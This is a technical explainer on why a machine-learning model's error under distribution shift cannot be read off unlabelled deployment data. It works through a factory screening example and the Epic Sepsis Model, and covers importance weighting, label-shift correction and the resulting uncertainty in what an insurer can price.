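# Estimating a deployed model's error on unfamiliar data, and what an insurer can price from it

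## What out-of-distribution error is

Out-of-distribution (OOD) error is the average error that a machine-learning model makes on cases from a different population than the one its developers trained and tested it on. For example, a bank might build a credit model on borrowers in one region and then use it to lend in another, or a hospital might buy a diagnostic model developed on other hospitals' patients. Models often do worse after such a move, but it is hard to measure how much worse because the correct answers for the new cases are missing or late. The bank may wait years to learn which borrowers defaulted. Whoever runs the model or pays for its mistakes has to make decisions in the meantime.

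### Model, label, loss and population

A *model*, for this purpose, is a function *f* that takes an input *X* (a photograph, a patient's record) and returns an answer *f(X)*. The *label* *Y* is the correct answer for that input. A *loss* function ℓ puts a number on the mismatch between the two; in the simplest version a wrong answer costs 1 and a right answer costs 0. The *expected error* is the average loss over a whole population *P* of inputs and their labels:

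$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

With the 0-or-1 loss, this is just the share of cases the model gets wrong.

The *source distribution*, $P_S$, is the population behind the training and validation data. The *deployment distribution*, $P_D$, is the population of inputs and labels in actual use. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sets up the problem in much the same way. If the two distributions are the same, the usual machine learning assumption of independent and identically distributed (IID) data holds. If they differ, there is a distribution shift, and OOD error is $R_{P_D}(f)$.

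Consider a screening model that sorts cases into faulty and sound, as a camera over a production line might. In the validation data 20% of cases are faulty. The model flags 90% of the faulty cases, and it also flags 20% of the sound ones. Per 1,000 validation cases:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 340 | 660 | 1,000 |

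The model misses 20 faults and raises 160 false alarms, so its error is 18%. It flags 34% of everything it screens, and slightly more than half of those flags (180 of 340) are correct.

Developers get a figure like that 18% from a held-out test set, a sample of source cases that they keep out of training. The average loss on the sample approaches $R_{P_S}(f)$ as the sample grows. With 1,000 cases the standard error is $\sqrt{0.18 \times 0.82 / 1000}$, or 1.2 percentage points, which puts the source error at roughly 16% to 20%. With 100,000 cases the range shrinks to about a quarter of a point either side. The calculation doesn't involve $P_D$, so a larger test set makes the estimate of the source error more precise but doesn't measure the error on any other population.

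*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a start-up that had this problem while developing a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy men was harder to get than blood from patients already in the system, so the company recruited university students as healthy controls. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly, because they differed in age, hormone levels, diet and many other ways unrelated to the disease. Any test set split off from those samples would have had the same defect, so the near-perfect score would have measured the classifier's accuracy on a population of sick older men and healthy students.

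### How the population can change

A joint distribution factors in two ways, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y|X) = P(Y)\,P(X|Y)$, and the standard kinds of shift differ in which factor moves.

Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, $P(X)$, changes, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. This happens, for example, when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs is used on cartoons. The pictures look different, but what counts as a cat has not changed. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) traces the idea to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira.

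Under *label shift*, also called prior probability shift or target shift, the mix of labels $P(Y)$ changes but the distribution of inputs for each label stays the same. For example, influenza is more common in January than in July, but it causes the same symptoms in both months.

*Concept shift* is a change in how likely each label is for the same input. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of a soft drink, whose correct name depends on where in the United States the speaker lives.

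The definitions of label shift and concept shift overlap, because the probability of the label given the input can change under both. Suppose that the share of faulty cases in the screening example doubled to 40% and nothing else changed. This would be pure label shift, but a flagged case would then be faulty 75% of the time, up from 53%. Bayes' theorem gives the new probabilities from the new label mix, as *Shift Happens* (2021) explains. Under concept shift, the relationship between input and label has changed in an unknown way, and the term is best kept for changes of that kind.

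As a rule of thumb for choosing between the two simpler assumptions, *Dive into Deep Learning* recommends covariate shift where the input causes the label, and label shift where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. But *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (2022) warns that nobody can know beforehand which of the two has occurred, and that the two assumptions tend to give noticeably different estimates.

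Using a model can also cause a shift. Suppose a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes repay more often than applicants in sneakers, and starts lending on that basis. Applicants notice and soon all wear Oxfords, but their finances have not improved. The chance of repayment given Oxfords has therefore fallen, which is concept shift.

In deployment, the screening model flags 55% of cases instead of 34%. A gap of 21 points is far too large to be chance over any reasonable number of cases, so the population has changed somehow. More cases may be faulty, new lighting may be making sound cases look faulty, or both. Inspectors have not yet checked the flagged cases, so nobody knows which flags are right, and the flag rate alone cannot distinguish these explanations.

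### What it gets confused with

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is a separate problem from estimating OOD error. An OOD detector scores each input by how unlike the training data it seems. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common detectors do even this unreliably. Some measure how far an input's internal features lie from those of the training inputs, and others measure how unsure the model is about which known class applies. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained only to tell cars from trucks may confidently label a dog a truck because some of the dog's features happen to match those it learned for separating vehicles.

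In one test, Li and colleagues trained an image network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. They measured how well a detector based on feature distance picked out the dogs, using the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a more unusual score than a randomly chosen familiar image. The AUC was 0.537, and guessing would give 0.5.

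Even a flawless detector would leave the error unknown, though. The model may classify a cartoon cat correctly even though it is unusual, and may misclassify a blurred photograph even if it is typical of the training data. The exception is an input like the dog, whose class is not among the model's possible answers. The model always gets such inputs wrong, so its error rate is at least their share of all inputs, and may be higher.

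Out-of-distribution error is also different from the gap between training error and test error. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* observes that a model's performance often looks excellent on the data used to develop it and much lower on separate data, even when both come from the same population. That drop is mostly overfitting, which means the model has learned chance patterns in its training sample, and a held-out test set can detect it. But a model with 18% error on both the training and test sets has no gap, and its error in deployment could still be anything.

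A model is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. A calibrated model can still be wrong often. In the screening example, a model that gave every case a 20% chance of being faulty would be perfectly calibrated on the source data, but it would call every case sound, find no faults, and err on 20% of cases. Calibration also depends on the population. If the share of faulty cases rose to 40%, that model's 20% estimate would be wrong. If a model did stay calibrated on the deployment distribution, its average confidence would equal its accuracy there, and its error could be estimated from confidence alone. However, checking that it stayed calibrated takes deployment labels.

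### The Epic Sepsis Model

In a well-known case, validation figures misled American hospitals about a model that scores inpatients for their risk of sepsis, which is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Epic Systems, a vendor of health-record software, developed and validated the model on about 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and hundreds of hospitals were using it by 2021.

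Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, meaning that the model would score a patient with sepsis higher than one without about four times in five. *Accuracy of the Epic Sepsis Prediction Model in a Regional Health System* (Bennett, Russell and colleagues, 2019), which had one co-author from Epic, reported 0.73 at five Colorado hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported 0.63 on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan.

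At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised alerts for 6,971 patients, 18% of the total, and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. Those counts imply 6,128 false alarms, so the model erred on about 20% of hospitalizations by the 0-or-1 loss. A model that never raised an alert would have erred on under 7%, but nobody would prefer it, because missing a case of sepsis does far more harm than a needless check. The 0-or-1 loss is convenient for explanation, but when one kind of mistake is this much more harmful than the other, the loss has to reflect the difference.

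A change of patients accounts for less of the fall from Epic's range to 0.63 than first appears, because the sepsis label changed too. According to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health-policy institute, IHPI, Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores from after clinicians had already acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the team, said that Epic was not wrong in its analysis; the two sides differed over what sepsis was and when it began.

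The patient population still seems to have mattered. The Colorado study also used diagnosis codes, but its result was below Epic's range. A later comparison of nine hospitals, summarised in University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

Epic released a second version in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. This time the outside results roughly matched Epic's own, which were 0.83 to 0.86. Two of the earlier sources of mismatch were also gone, because each health system had tuned the model on its own past patients and Epic had trained it on the same clinical definition of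 sepsis that the evaluators used (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). More than 100 organizations were still using the first version in August 2025.

AUC measures how well a model ranks patients against one another, so even the good AUCs in the 2026 results don't determine how many alerts will be wrong. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. The score needed to catch that 60% ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another.

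### Who needs the number

The operator of a model needs its OOD error to decide whether to keep it running, retrain it or have a person review every flag. A regulator needs it to judge whether the model is fit for the use its vendor sells it for. Singh took the Michigan results as a reason for more oversight of clinical software. Some decisions require only a comparison, as when a hospital choosing between two sepsis models needs to know which has the lower error on its own patients.

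A ranking of models by error rate is not enough for an insurer who covers the losses from a model's mistakes, because the premium depends on how many mistakes to expect. Suppose one model errs on 2% of cases and another on 4%. If the rates were 9% and 18% instead, the ranking would be the same, but the insurer should expect to pay out four and a half times as much whichever model the customer picks, assuming every mistake costs the same.

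## Why unlabelled data alone cannot reveal the error

Before any deployment labels arrive, someone trying to price the screening model has the model, its labelled validation cases, and as many unlabelled deployment cases as the operator cares to collect. The model flags 55% of the deployment cases, up from 34% in validation. All of this information is compatible with almost any error rate in deployment.

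### One flag rate, several error rates

Suppose the change is pure label shift. The model then still flags 90% of the faulty cases and 20% of the sound ones. If π is the share of faulty cases in deployment, the flag rate has to satisfy

$$0.9\,\pi + 0.2\,(1-\pi) = 0.55$$

which gives π = 0.5. Half the cases are now faulty. The model misses 10% of those and raises false alarms on 20% of the rest, so its error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 15%. (*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves the general version of this formula, for a population made up of several groups.) The error has fallen from 18%, because the model does better on faulty cases than on sound ones and there are now more faulty cases.

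Now suppose it is covariate shift, so that any given input is as likely to be faulty as before. To keep the arithmetic short, treat the flag as the only thing anyone knows about an input. In validation, 160 of the 340 flagged cases were sound (47.1%) and 20 of the 660 unflagged cases were faulty (3.0%). If those two rates hold and only the proportion of flags changes, the error is 0.55 × 0.471 + 0.45 × 0.030, or 27.2%. Per 1,000 deployment cases:

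| | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 550 | 550 |
| Faulty | 500 | 304.8 |
| Missed faults | 50 | 13.6 |
| False alarms | 100 | 258.8 |
| Error | 15% | 27.2% |

So the model has improved if we assume label shift, but got worse if we assume covariate shift. The mix of missed faults and false alarms also differs. If a missed fault costs more than about 4.4 times as much as a false alarm, the total cost is higher under label shift, despite the lower error rate. An insurer who chose covariate shift as the cautious assumption could therefore charge too little.

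Without any restriction on how labels relate to inputs, a flag rate of 55% is compatible with any error from 0% to 100%. The error would be 0% if every flagged case were faulty and every unflagged case sound, and 100% if the reverse were true.

Collecting more unlabelled cases only makes the flag rate more precise. With 1,000 deployment cases, the flag rate has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. If the validation rates are exact, this gives a standard error of 0.2 points on the 15% estimate and 0.7 points on the 27.2% estimate. A million cases would make both standard errors negligible, but the estimates would still be 12 points apart. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for classifiers that return a set of plausible labels instead of a single answer. Even with unlimited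 unlabelled inputs, a method that has to be reliable under every compatible labelling must return larger sets than it needs under one of them.

Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, the flag rate must lie between 20% (no faults) and 90% (all faults), so a rate of 95% would have ruled out label shift. With the full images, the operator could run more sensitive checks of this kind and refine the 27.2%, since some flagged images are more doubtful than others. But as long as the source data cover the new inputs, no such check can refute covariate shift, because it is a claim about labels and allows any mix of inputs. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) relies on covariate shift to estimate deployment error in advance, and acknowledges that observable data cannot directly test this assumption.

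### The general result

An error rate is *identifiable* if the available data and assumptions leave only one possible value for it. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) consider the best case, in which the source distribution, including its labels, and the distribution of deployment inputs are known exactly. They show in Proposition 1 that, even then, an arbitrary classifier's accuracy in deployment is identifiable if and only if the assumptions about the shift determine a unique $P_D(Y|X)$, the probability of each label given each input.

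One direction is easy. Anyone who knows the inputs and the label probabilities can calculate the error of any classifier. For the other direction, suppose that two different sets of label probabilities both fit everything known. Write *p(x)* and *p′(x)* for the probability that input *x* is faulty under each. Now build a classifier that answers "sound" wherever *p* is larger than *p′* and "faulty" wherever it is smaller. This classifier does worse under *p* than under *p′* at every input where the two differ, and the gap between its two error rates is

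$$R_{p}(f) - R_{p'}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X\sim P_D}\,\big|p(X)-p'(X)\big| > 0$$

The data are the same in both cases, so they can't determine which error rate is the true one.

The qualifier "for an arbitrary classifier" is needed because, for one particular model, the differences between *p* and *p′* might cancel out, leaving the same error under both. An estimator could also rely on an assumption about the model, such as that it stays calibrated in deployment. But that is again an assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs in deployment, and checking it requires labels.

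Garg and colleagues' Corollary 1, that no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift, follows directly. In their example, each input is a number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves, one for each label, and the relative size of the curves changes in deployment. The new inputs are equally consistent with label shift and covariate shift, but the two assumptions generally give different errors for the same classifier. Garg and colleagues claim that the two errors differ for every classifier, which is slightly too strong because the last step of their derivation has a sign error. With the sign corrected, there are exceptions, such as a classifier whose threshold is midway between two curves that were equally common in the source data. The corollary still holds, since it needs only one classifier for which the two errors differ.

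The same paper proposes a label-free estimator based on the model's confidence, and states that this estimator must also fail on some shifts.

### A bound with a term that needs labels

An insurer could work with a reliable ceiling on the error instead of an exact figure. The best-known one comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Leaving out an allowance for sampling noise, it is

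$$R_{P_D}(f) \;\le\; R_{P_S}(f) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(P_S,P_D) + \lambda$$

The first term is the source error, which can be measured on a validation set. The second term, *d*, is a distance between the source inputs and the deployment inputs. Any two classifiers from the family that *f* belongs to may disagree more often on one set of inputs than on the other, and *d* is twice the largest such difference across all pairs. Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so *d* can be estimated from unlabelled data, though finding the pair with the largest difference is computationally hard.

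The third term, λ, is the lowest combined error (source error plus deployment error) that any single classifier in the family achieves. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both populations.

The proof takes three steps. Let *h\** be the classifier that achieves λ.

1. Wherever *f* is wrong in deployment, either *h\** is wrong too or the two disagree. So the deployment error of *f* is at most the deployment error of *h\** plus their rate of disagreement there.
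2. That rate of disagreement is at most half of *d* above their rate of disagreement on source inputs.
3. On source inputs they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so they disagree there at most as often as their two source errors combined.

Adding these up gives the bound.

In the screening example, with the flag as the only input, the family has four rules: trust the flag, reverse it, call everything faulty, or call everything sound. Half the distance equals the rise in the flag rate, 21 points, so the measurable part of the bound is 18% + 21% = 39%, whatever has happened to the labels. Under label shift, the best single rule is to trust the flag, so λ is 18% + 15% = 33% and the ceiling is 72%, for a true error of 15%. Under covariate shift, λ is 45% and the ceiling is 84%. If every label is the opposite of the model's answer, λ is 65% and the ceiling is 104%, which is correct,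 since the true error is 100%, but uninformative, since no error rate can exceed 100%. An insurer who dropped λ and used 39% as the ceiling would be above the true error in the first two cases but far below it in the third.

Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged that estimating λ would have required enough labelled deployment data to make the bound unnecessary. They tested the theory by training classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews of products such as books or kitchenware, then using them on reviews of clothing. They assumed λ was negligible, reasoning that words of praise mean much the same for any product. That seems reasonable for reviews, but it comes from a judgment about the task, not from the unlabelled data. The distance was useful for comparing product types, since training on more distant ones led to higher error. It was useless as a ceiling on the error for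 books and DVDs, where the distance term alone was well above one half, the error rate of random guessing. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, describe bounds of this family as usually vacuous in practice.

Developers can shrink the distance by training a network so that source and deployment inputs look alike in its internal features. The bound still needs λ, however. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that such alignment can increase λ while shrinking the distance. In *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues construct a case where aligned features and a low source error don't guarantee a low deployment error.

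### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) examines whether a cleverer method could do without one of these terms. It considers any procedure that takes labelled source cases and unlabelled deployment cases and produces a classifier, under three possible assumptions, which are that the distance is small, that λ is small, and that covariate shift holds. The first two together are enough for successful learning, but covariate shift combined with only one of them is not. With either of those combinations, for any procedure and any sample sizes, there are problems on which the classifier has at least an even chance of being wrong on half or more of the deployment cases.

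Their simplest example puts evenly spaced points on a line. The source distribution uses only the odd-numbered points, all labelled 0, and the deployment distribution uses only the even-numbered points, all labelled 1. If the points are close together, the two sets of inputs are almost indistinguishable to any simple classifier. Covariate shift holds too, because no point's label changes. A classifier that fits the source data perfectly by predicting 0 everywhere is wrong on every deployment point.

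The proofs of the theorems use two possible labellings that agree on all the source points and are opposite on all the deployment points. The procedure receives the same data either way, so it produces the same classifier. The classifier's errors under the two labellings add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more.

These theorems are about training a classifier, but the same argument applies to estimating the error of a fixed one. If a model's error is 10% under the first labelling, it is 90% under the second, so any single estimate is off by at least 40 percentage points under one of the two labellings.

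This is consistent with Garg and colleagues' result that covariate shift is enough to identify the error, because they assumed perfect knowledge of the distributions and that every kind of deployment input also occurs in the source data. In real samples of photographs or patient records, practically no input occurs twice. Covariate shift then gives no information about a new photograph's label unless we also assume that similar photographs tend to have similar labels. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples* shows that unlabelled deployment data can provably help with learning under strong assumptions, but that the total amount of data required grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

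### Are the worst cases relevant?

An obvious objection to the impossibility results is that they use artificial examples, such as a model deployed on the even-numbered points of a line. Real shifts have causes, such as new equipment, another season or a different clientele, and these change the data in limited ways. Rosenfeld and Garg make a careful version of this argument, starting from the premise that the true labels aren't chosen to make a particular model fail. If every reasonably simple labelling that fits the source data would give the model a low error in deployment, then a low error is more likely than a very complicated true labelling. On this view, the results are correct, but an operator can learn little from them about any actual deployment. Han and colleagues likewise don't present their worst case as a claim about every deployment.

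I would accept most of this for the line of points, but it doesn't help with the screening example.

Label shift, such as more faulty parts, and covariate shift, such as new lighting, are both ordinary, structured changes in a factory, yet they give different error estimates, 15% and 27.2%. Ordinary deployments can also involve concept shift. The Michigan team defined sepsis differently from Epic, so the same patient record could carry a different label, and no number of unlabelled records would have revealed the difference.

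The other reply is that "real shifts are structured" is itself an empirical claim, and each new shift requires a specific claim about its structure. Rosenfeld and Garg accept this. They write that bounding the error is impossible without assumptions, and that anyone who trusts an estimator because it did well in past experiments is implicitly assuming that whatever made it work will hold for the next shift. Evidence for that has to come from labelled deployments that resemble the new one. The field still relies heavily on such assumptions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) calls the problem ill-posed if the deployment distribution can differ arbitrarily. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) observes that most work on estimating performance makes strong assumptions about where the change originates, whereas its own method allows for population changes and data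 faults at the same time.

### Worst cases over a limited set of shifts

One can name the changes that seem possible and find the highest error among them, which is a middle course between assuming one exact kind of shift and allowing every kind. *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria, 2020) presents a method for this that needs only the labelled source data. The user chooses which variables may change, which must keep their distribution, and a proportion of the evaluation cases, say 60%. The method then searches for the 60% on which the model's average loss is highest, selecting only on the variables that may change and preserving the distribution of the fixed ones. A smaller proportion allows a more extreme shift.

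If only the flag may change in the screening example, the worst subset keeps all the flagged cases and discards unflagged ones:

| Share of validation cases kept | Flagged among them | Worst-case error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 34% | 18.0% |
| 80% | 42.5% | 21.7% |
| 61.8% | 55% | 27.2% |
| 40% | 85% | 40.5% |
| 34% | 100% | 47.1% |

The row with 55% flagged matches the covariate-shift estimate because the method keeps the error rates among flagged and unflagged cases fixed. If the user instead lets the share of faulty cases change, the error is highest when there are no faults, and it never exceeds 20%. The estimate therefore depends more on what is allowed to change than on the amount of data.

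Subbaswamy and colleagues checked the method on a sepsis model from one hospital, where clinicians ordered a laboratory test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital in the same network. They let test ordering vary while holding demographics and disease status fixed, and found that the worst 39% of the first hospital's evaluation cases had the second hospital's ordering rate. The model's actual accuracy at the second hospital was close to the estimate for that subset and well within the estimate's 95% confidence interval. This is encouraging, but it is one comparison between two hospitals with similar patients, which differed mainly in test ordering, the factor they had chosen to vary.

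The method can't cover situations missing from the source data. Data from an emergency department, for instance, can't show how well a model would perform in intensive care, where different things happen to patients. Extreme shifts also require far more data, because the variance of the estimate grows with the inverse square of the proportion kept, so keeping 10% multiplies the variance by 100.

The main drawback is that a set of shifts broad enough to be safe may give an upper limit on error too high to be useful, and may include absurd cases. In one example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), the unconstrained worst case is a hospital that tests all of its healthy patients and none of its sick ones. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) derives label-free limits on how far prediction sets can fall short of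 their promised reliability, but warns that these limits may be relatively loose without prior knowledge of the shift.

Unlabelled deployment data can narrow the range of possible error once someone has set limits on how far the model's performance may have changed. Suppose the operator is confident that the screening model still catches 90% of faults, but thinks the new lighting may have raised the false-alarm rate from 20% to as much as 40%. If the model flags 55% of cases, then between 30% and 50% of cases must be faulty, and the error must be between 15% and 31%. If the false-alarm rate could be as high as 55%, there might be no faulty cases at all, and the error could reach 55%. An insurer could work with 31% if someone can justify the 40% limit on false alarms. The straightforward way to justify it is to photograph a few hundred known sound parts under the new lights and count the flags,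 which means collecting labelled data.

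## Reweighting old labelled data to match new inputs

The screening model's two error estimates, 27.2% under covariate shift and 15% under label shift, are both weighted averages of the losses on the labelled validation cases. The weights are chosen to make the weighted sample resemble the deployment population. They depend on the input under covariate shift and on the label under label shift.

### Weighting by input

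Under covariate shift, the weight of an input *x* is its density in deployment divided by its density in the source, $w(x) = p_D(x)/p_S(x)$. Write *r(x)* for the model's expected loss on input *x*, which is the same in both populations if covariate shift holds. Then

$$R_{P_D}(f)=\int p_D(x)\,r(x)\,dx=\int p_S(x)\,\frac{p_D(x)}{p_S(x)}\,r(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P_S}\big[w(X)\,\ell(f(X),Y)\big]$$

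The last expression is an average over the source distribution, where labels exist, so a developer can estimate it by multiplying each validation loss by its weight and averaging. The middle step divides by $p_S(x)$, so it works only if every kind of input that occurs in deployment also occurs in the source.

In the screening example, flagged cases made up 34% of the validation data but make up 55% of the deployment data, so each gets a weight of 0.55/0.34, or 1.62. Each unflagged case gets a weight of 0.45/0.66, or 0.68. Weighting the validation mistakes this way again gives an estimated error rate of 27.2%.

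Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000) uses these weights to fit models, not to evaluate them. It shows that in large samples, fitting doesn't need the weights if the model has the correct form. Evaluation still does, because even a model of the correct form makes more mistakes on hard inputs than on easy ones, so its average error depends on how common each kind is.

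The developer doesn't know either density, so they have to estimate the ratio from data. Estimating each density separately and then dividing tends to work poorly, according to *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection*, because density estimation is hard. A common alternative is to pool equal numbers of source and deployment inputs and train a second classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives an input *x* a probability *g(x)* of having come from deployment, then by Bayes' theorem the weight of *x* is the odds, $g(x)/(1-g(x))$.

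For example, a pool of 1,000 validation and 1,000 deployment cases from the screening model would contain 890 flagged cases, 550 of them from deployment. A good classifier would give any flagged case a 61.8% chance of coming from deployment, so the odds are 0.618/0.382, or 1.62 again. This calculation doesn't require knowing which deployment cases are faulty.

### The cost in precision

Weighting makes an estimate noisier because some cases count for more than others. The usual measure of the loss is the *effective sample size*:

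$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If the losses vary about equally at every weight, a weighted average over *n* cases is roughly as precise as a plain average over $n_{\text{eff}}$ cases. The weights in the screening example vary only moderately, so its 1,000 labels give an $n_{\text{eff}}$ of about 836. The standard error of the 27.2% estimate is therefore about 1.5 percentage points, ignoring sampling error in the flag rate. With 1,000 labels from deployment, the standard error would have been 1.4 points.

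Reweighting can make the error estimate much less precise when inputs common in deployment are rare in the validation set. Suppose that parts from a new supplier are 1% of 1,000 validation cases but 50% of deployment cases. Those ten validation cases then have a weight of 50 each and the other 990 a weight of about 0.5, so the estimate is about as precise as one from 40 equally weighted labels. One more mistake among the ten would raise the estimated error rate by five percentage points. Labelling a hundred more of the new supplier's parts would help, but collecting another million unlabelled photographs wouldn't.

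Practitioners often cap large weights to make the estimate less variable. A cap of 5 would raise the effective sample size here to about 600, which would make the estimate look precise. But the new supplier's parts would then make up only 9% of the weighted sample instead of 50%, so the estimate would describe the wrong population.

### Inputs with no counterpart in the source

If the validation data contain none of the new supplier's parts, no weighting can represent them. If those parts make up 10% of deployment and the estimated error on the other 90% is 27.2%, the overall error could be anything from 24.5% to 34.5%. The effective sample size does not reflect this uncertainty, because it depends only on the weights of the source cases.

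Reweighting can also fail when old and new inputs differ in ways that don't affect the model's error. *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which inputs have two features, only one of which affects the model's loss. The other lies between 0 and 1 in the old data and between −1 and 0 in the new data. None of the old inputs could have come from the new data, so they all get a weight of zero, and the estimated error is zero too. A date printed in the corner of each factory photograph would have the same effect. Using a stronger classifier to tell old inputs from new ones would make this failure more likely, because it would be better at finding the date.

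### Weighting by named slices

Chen and colleagues therefore weight examples by a few named properties instead of the raw input. The user writes yes-or-no rules, called slicing functions, for the ways the population may have changed, such as whether a picture is blurry or a sentence contains the word "not". The weights depend on how common each combination of answers is before and after the shift. The screening calculation also worked this way, with the flag as its only slicing function.

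Reweighting by slices reduces the number of dimensions and leaves out irrelevant differences like the date. But it requires the average error within each combination of slices to be the same in the old and new data. If something else that affects the error has changed, the estimate is biased, however many cases there are.

In one test, a model classified faces as male or female, and the share of blurry pictures rose from 1% to 30%. With a single slice for blur, the estimated accuracy was within 0.16 percentage points of the true accuracy on average. For the larger of the two networks tested, the estimate was off by 0.53 points with weights from an old-versus-new classifier and by 1.74 points with no correction. But the test was easy, because the researchers created the shift by changing the same property that the slice recorded.

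They also tried a shift they hadn't constructed, using eight models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The source sentences came from one genre and the new ones from many. They sliced the data only by the model's answer and how uncertain it was.

| Method | Average error (points) | Worst of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.2 | 15.6 |
| Old-versus-new classifier | 5.5 | 17.9 |
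| Slices | 3.6 | 5.9 |

The classifier-based weights helped a little on average, but their worst result was worse than making no correction at all.

In a third test, the accuracy of the estimate depended heavily on the choice of slices. In the new data, the second sentence always reused words from the first. A slice for reused words left the estimate off by 16.9 points, because the labels within that slice had changed. The second sentence failed to follow from the first in only 1.7% of such source pairs, but in half of the new ones. Adding further slices reduced the error in the estimate to 5.9 points, and adding the output of the old-versus-new classifier as a slice reduced it to 0.6. An operator without deployment labels couldn't have known which set of slices was good enough. The researchers had also moved 1% of the new data, with its labels, into the source to make the problem tractable.

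### Weighting by label

Under label shift, a case's weight is its label's share of the deployment data divided by that label's share of the source data. Since the deployment share is unknown, the operator has to infer it from the model's answers. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, do this with the model's *confusion matrix*, a table of how often it gives each answer for each label. They note that epidemiologists used a similar estimator in the 1960s.

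1. Tabulate answers against labels on held-out validation cases.
2. Count the answers in deployment.
3. Solve for the label mix that would produce those counts. In the screening example, this is the equation that put the share of faulty cases at 50%.
4. Divide each label's new share by its old one. Faulty cases get a weight of 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, and sound cases 0.5/0.8, or 0.625.
5. Average the weighted losses, which gives 15% again.

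With more than two labels, steps 3 and 4 become a system of linear equations. Let *C* be the matrix whose entry in row *i* and column *j* is the share of source cases with answer *i* and label *j*, and let μ list the share of each answer in deployment. The weights are $w = C^{-1}\mu$.

Besides label shift, the method requires that every label found in deployment also occurs in the source, and that *C* is invertible. For two labels, invertibility means that the model flags faulty and sound cases at different rates. The model may otherwise be inaccurate, biased or badly calibrated, but a poor model makes the estimate noisy. The screening model flags 90% of faulty cases and 20% of sound ones, a gap of 70 points, so an error of one point in the deployment flag rate becomes an error of 1.4 points in the estimated share of faulty cases. If the model flagged 60% of faulty cases and 50% of sound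 ones, the same one-point error would become an error of ten points.

The equations give impossible answers if the flag rate is outside the range that label shift allows. A rate of 15%, for example, would imply that −7% of cases are faulty. A small sample can produce such a result by chance. Lipton and colleagues set negative weights to zero before retraining a classifier. They also suggest checking for label shift more fully by reweighting the old inputs by their estimated label weights and seeing whether their features then match those of the new inputs. A clear mismatch rules out label shift, but a match doesn't confirm it.

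Their experiments used handwritten digits and small photographs, with a label mix they had altered themselves. This guaranteed that the label shift assumption held, so the experiments couldn't test it.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (2002), use the model's probabilities instead of its final answers. Their method is a form of *expectation-maximisation*, which alternates between estimating the hidden labels and re-estimating the label mix:

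1. Start with the source mix, 20% faulty.
2. For each deployment case, multiply the model's probability for each label by the current share of that label divided by its source share, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one.
3. Average these adjusted probabilities over all deployment cases to get a new mix.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the mix stops changing.

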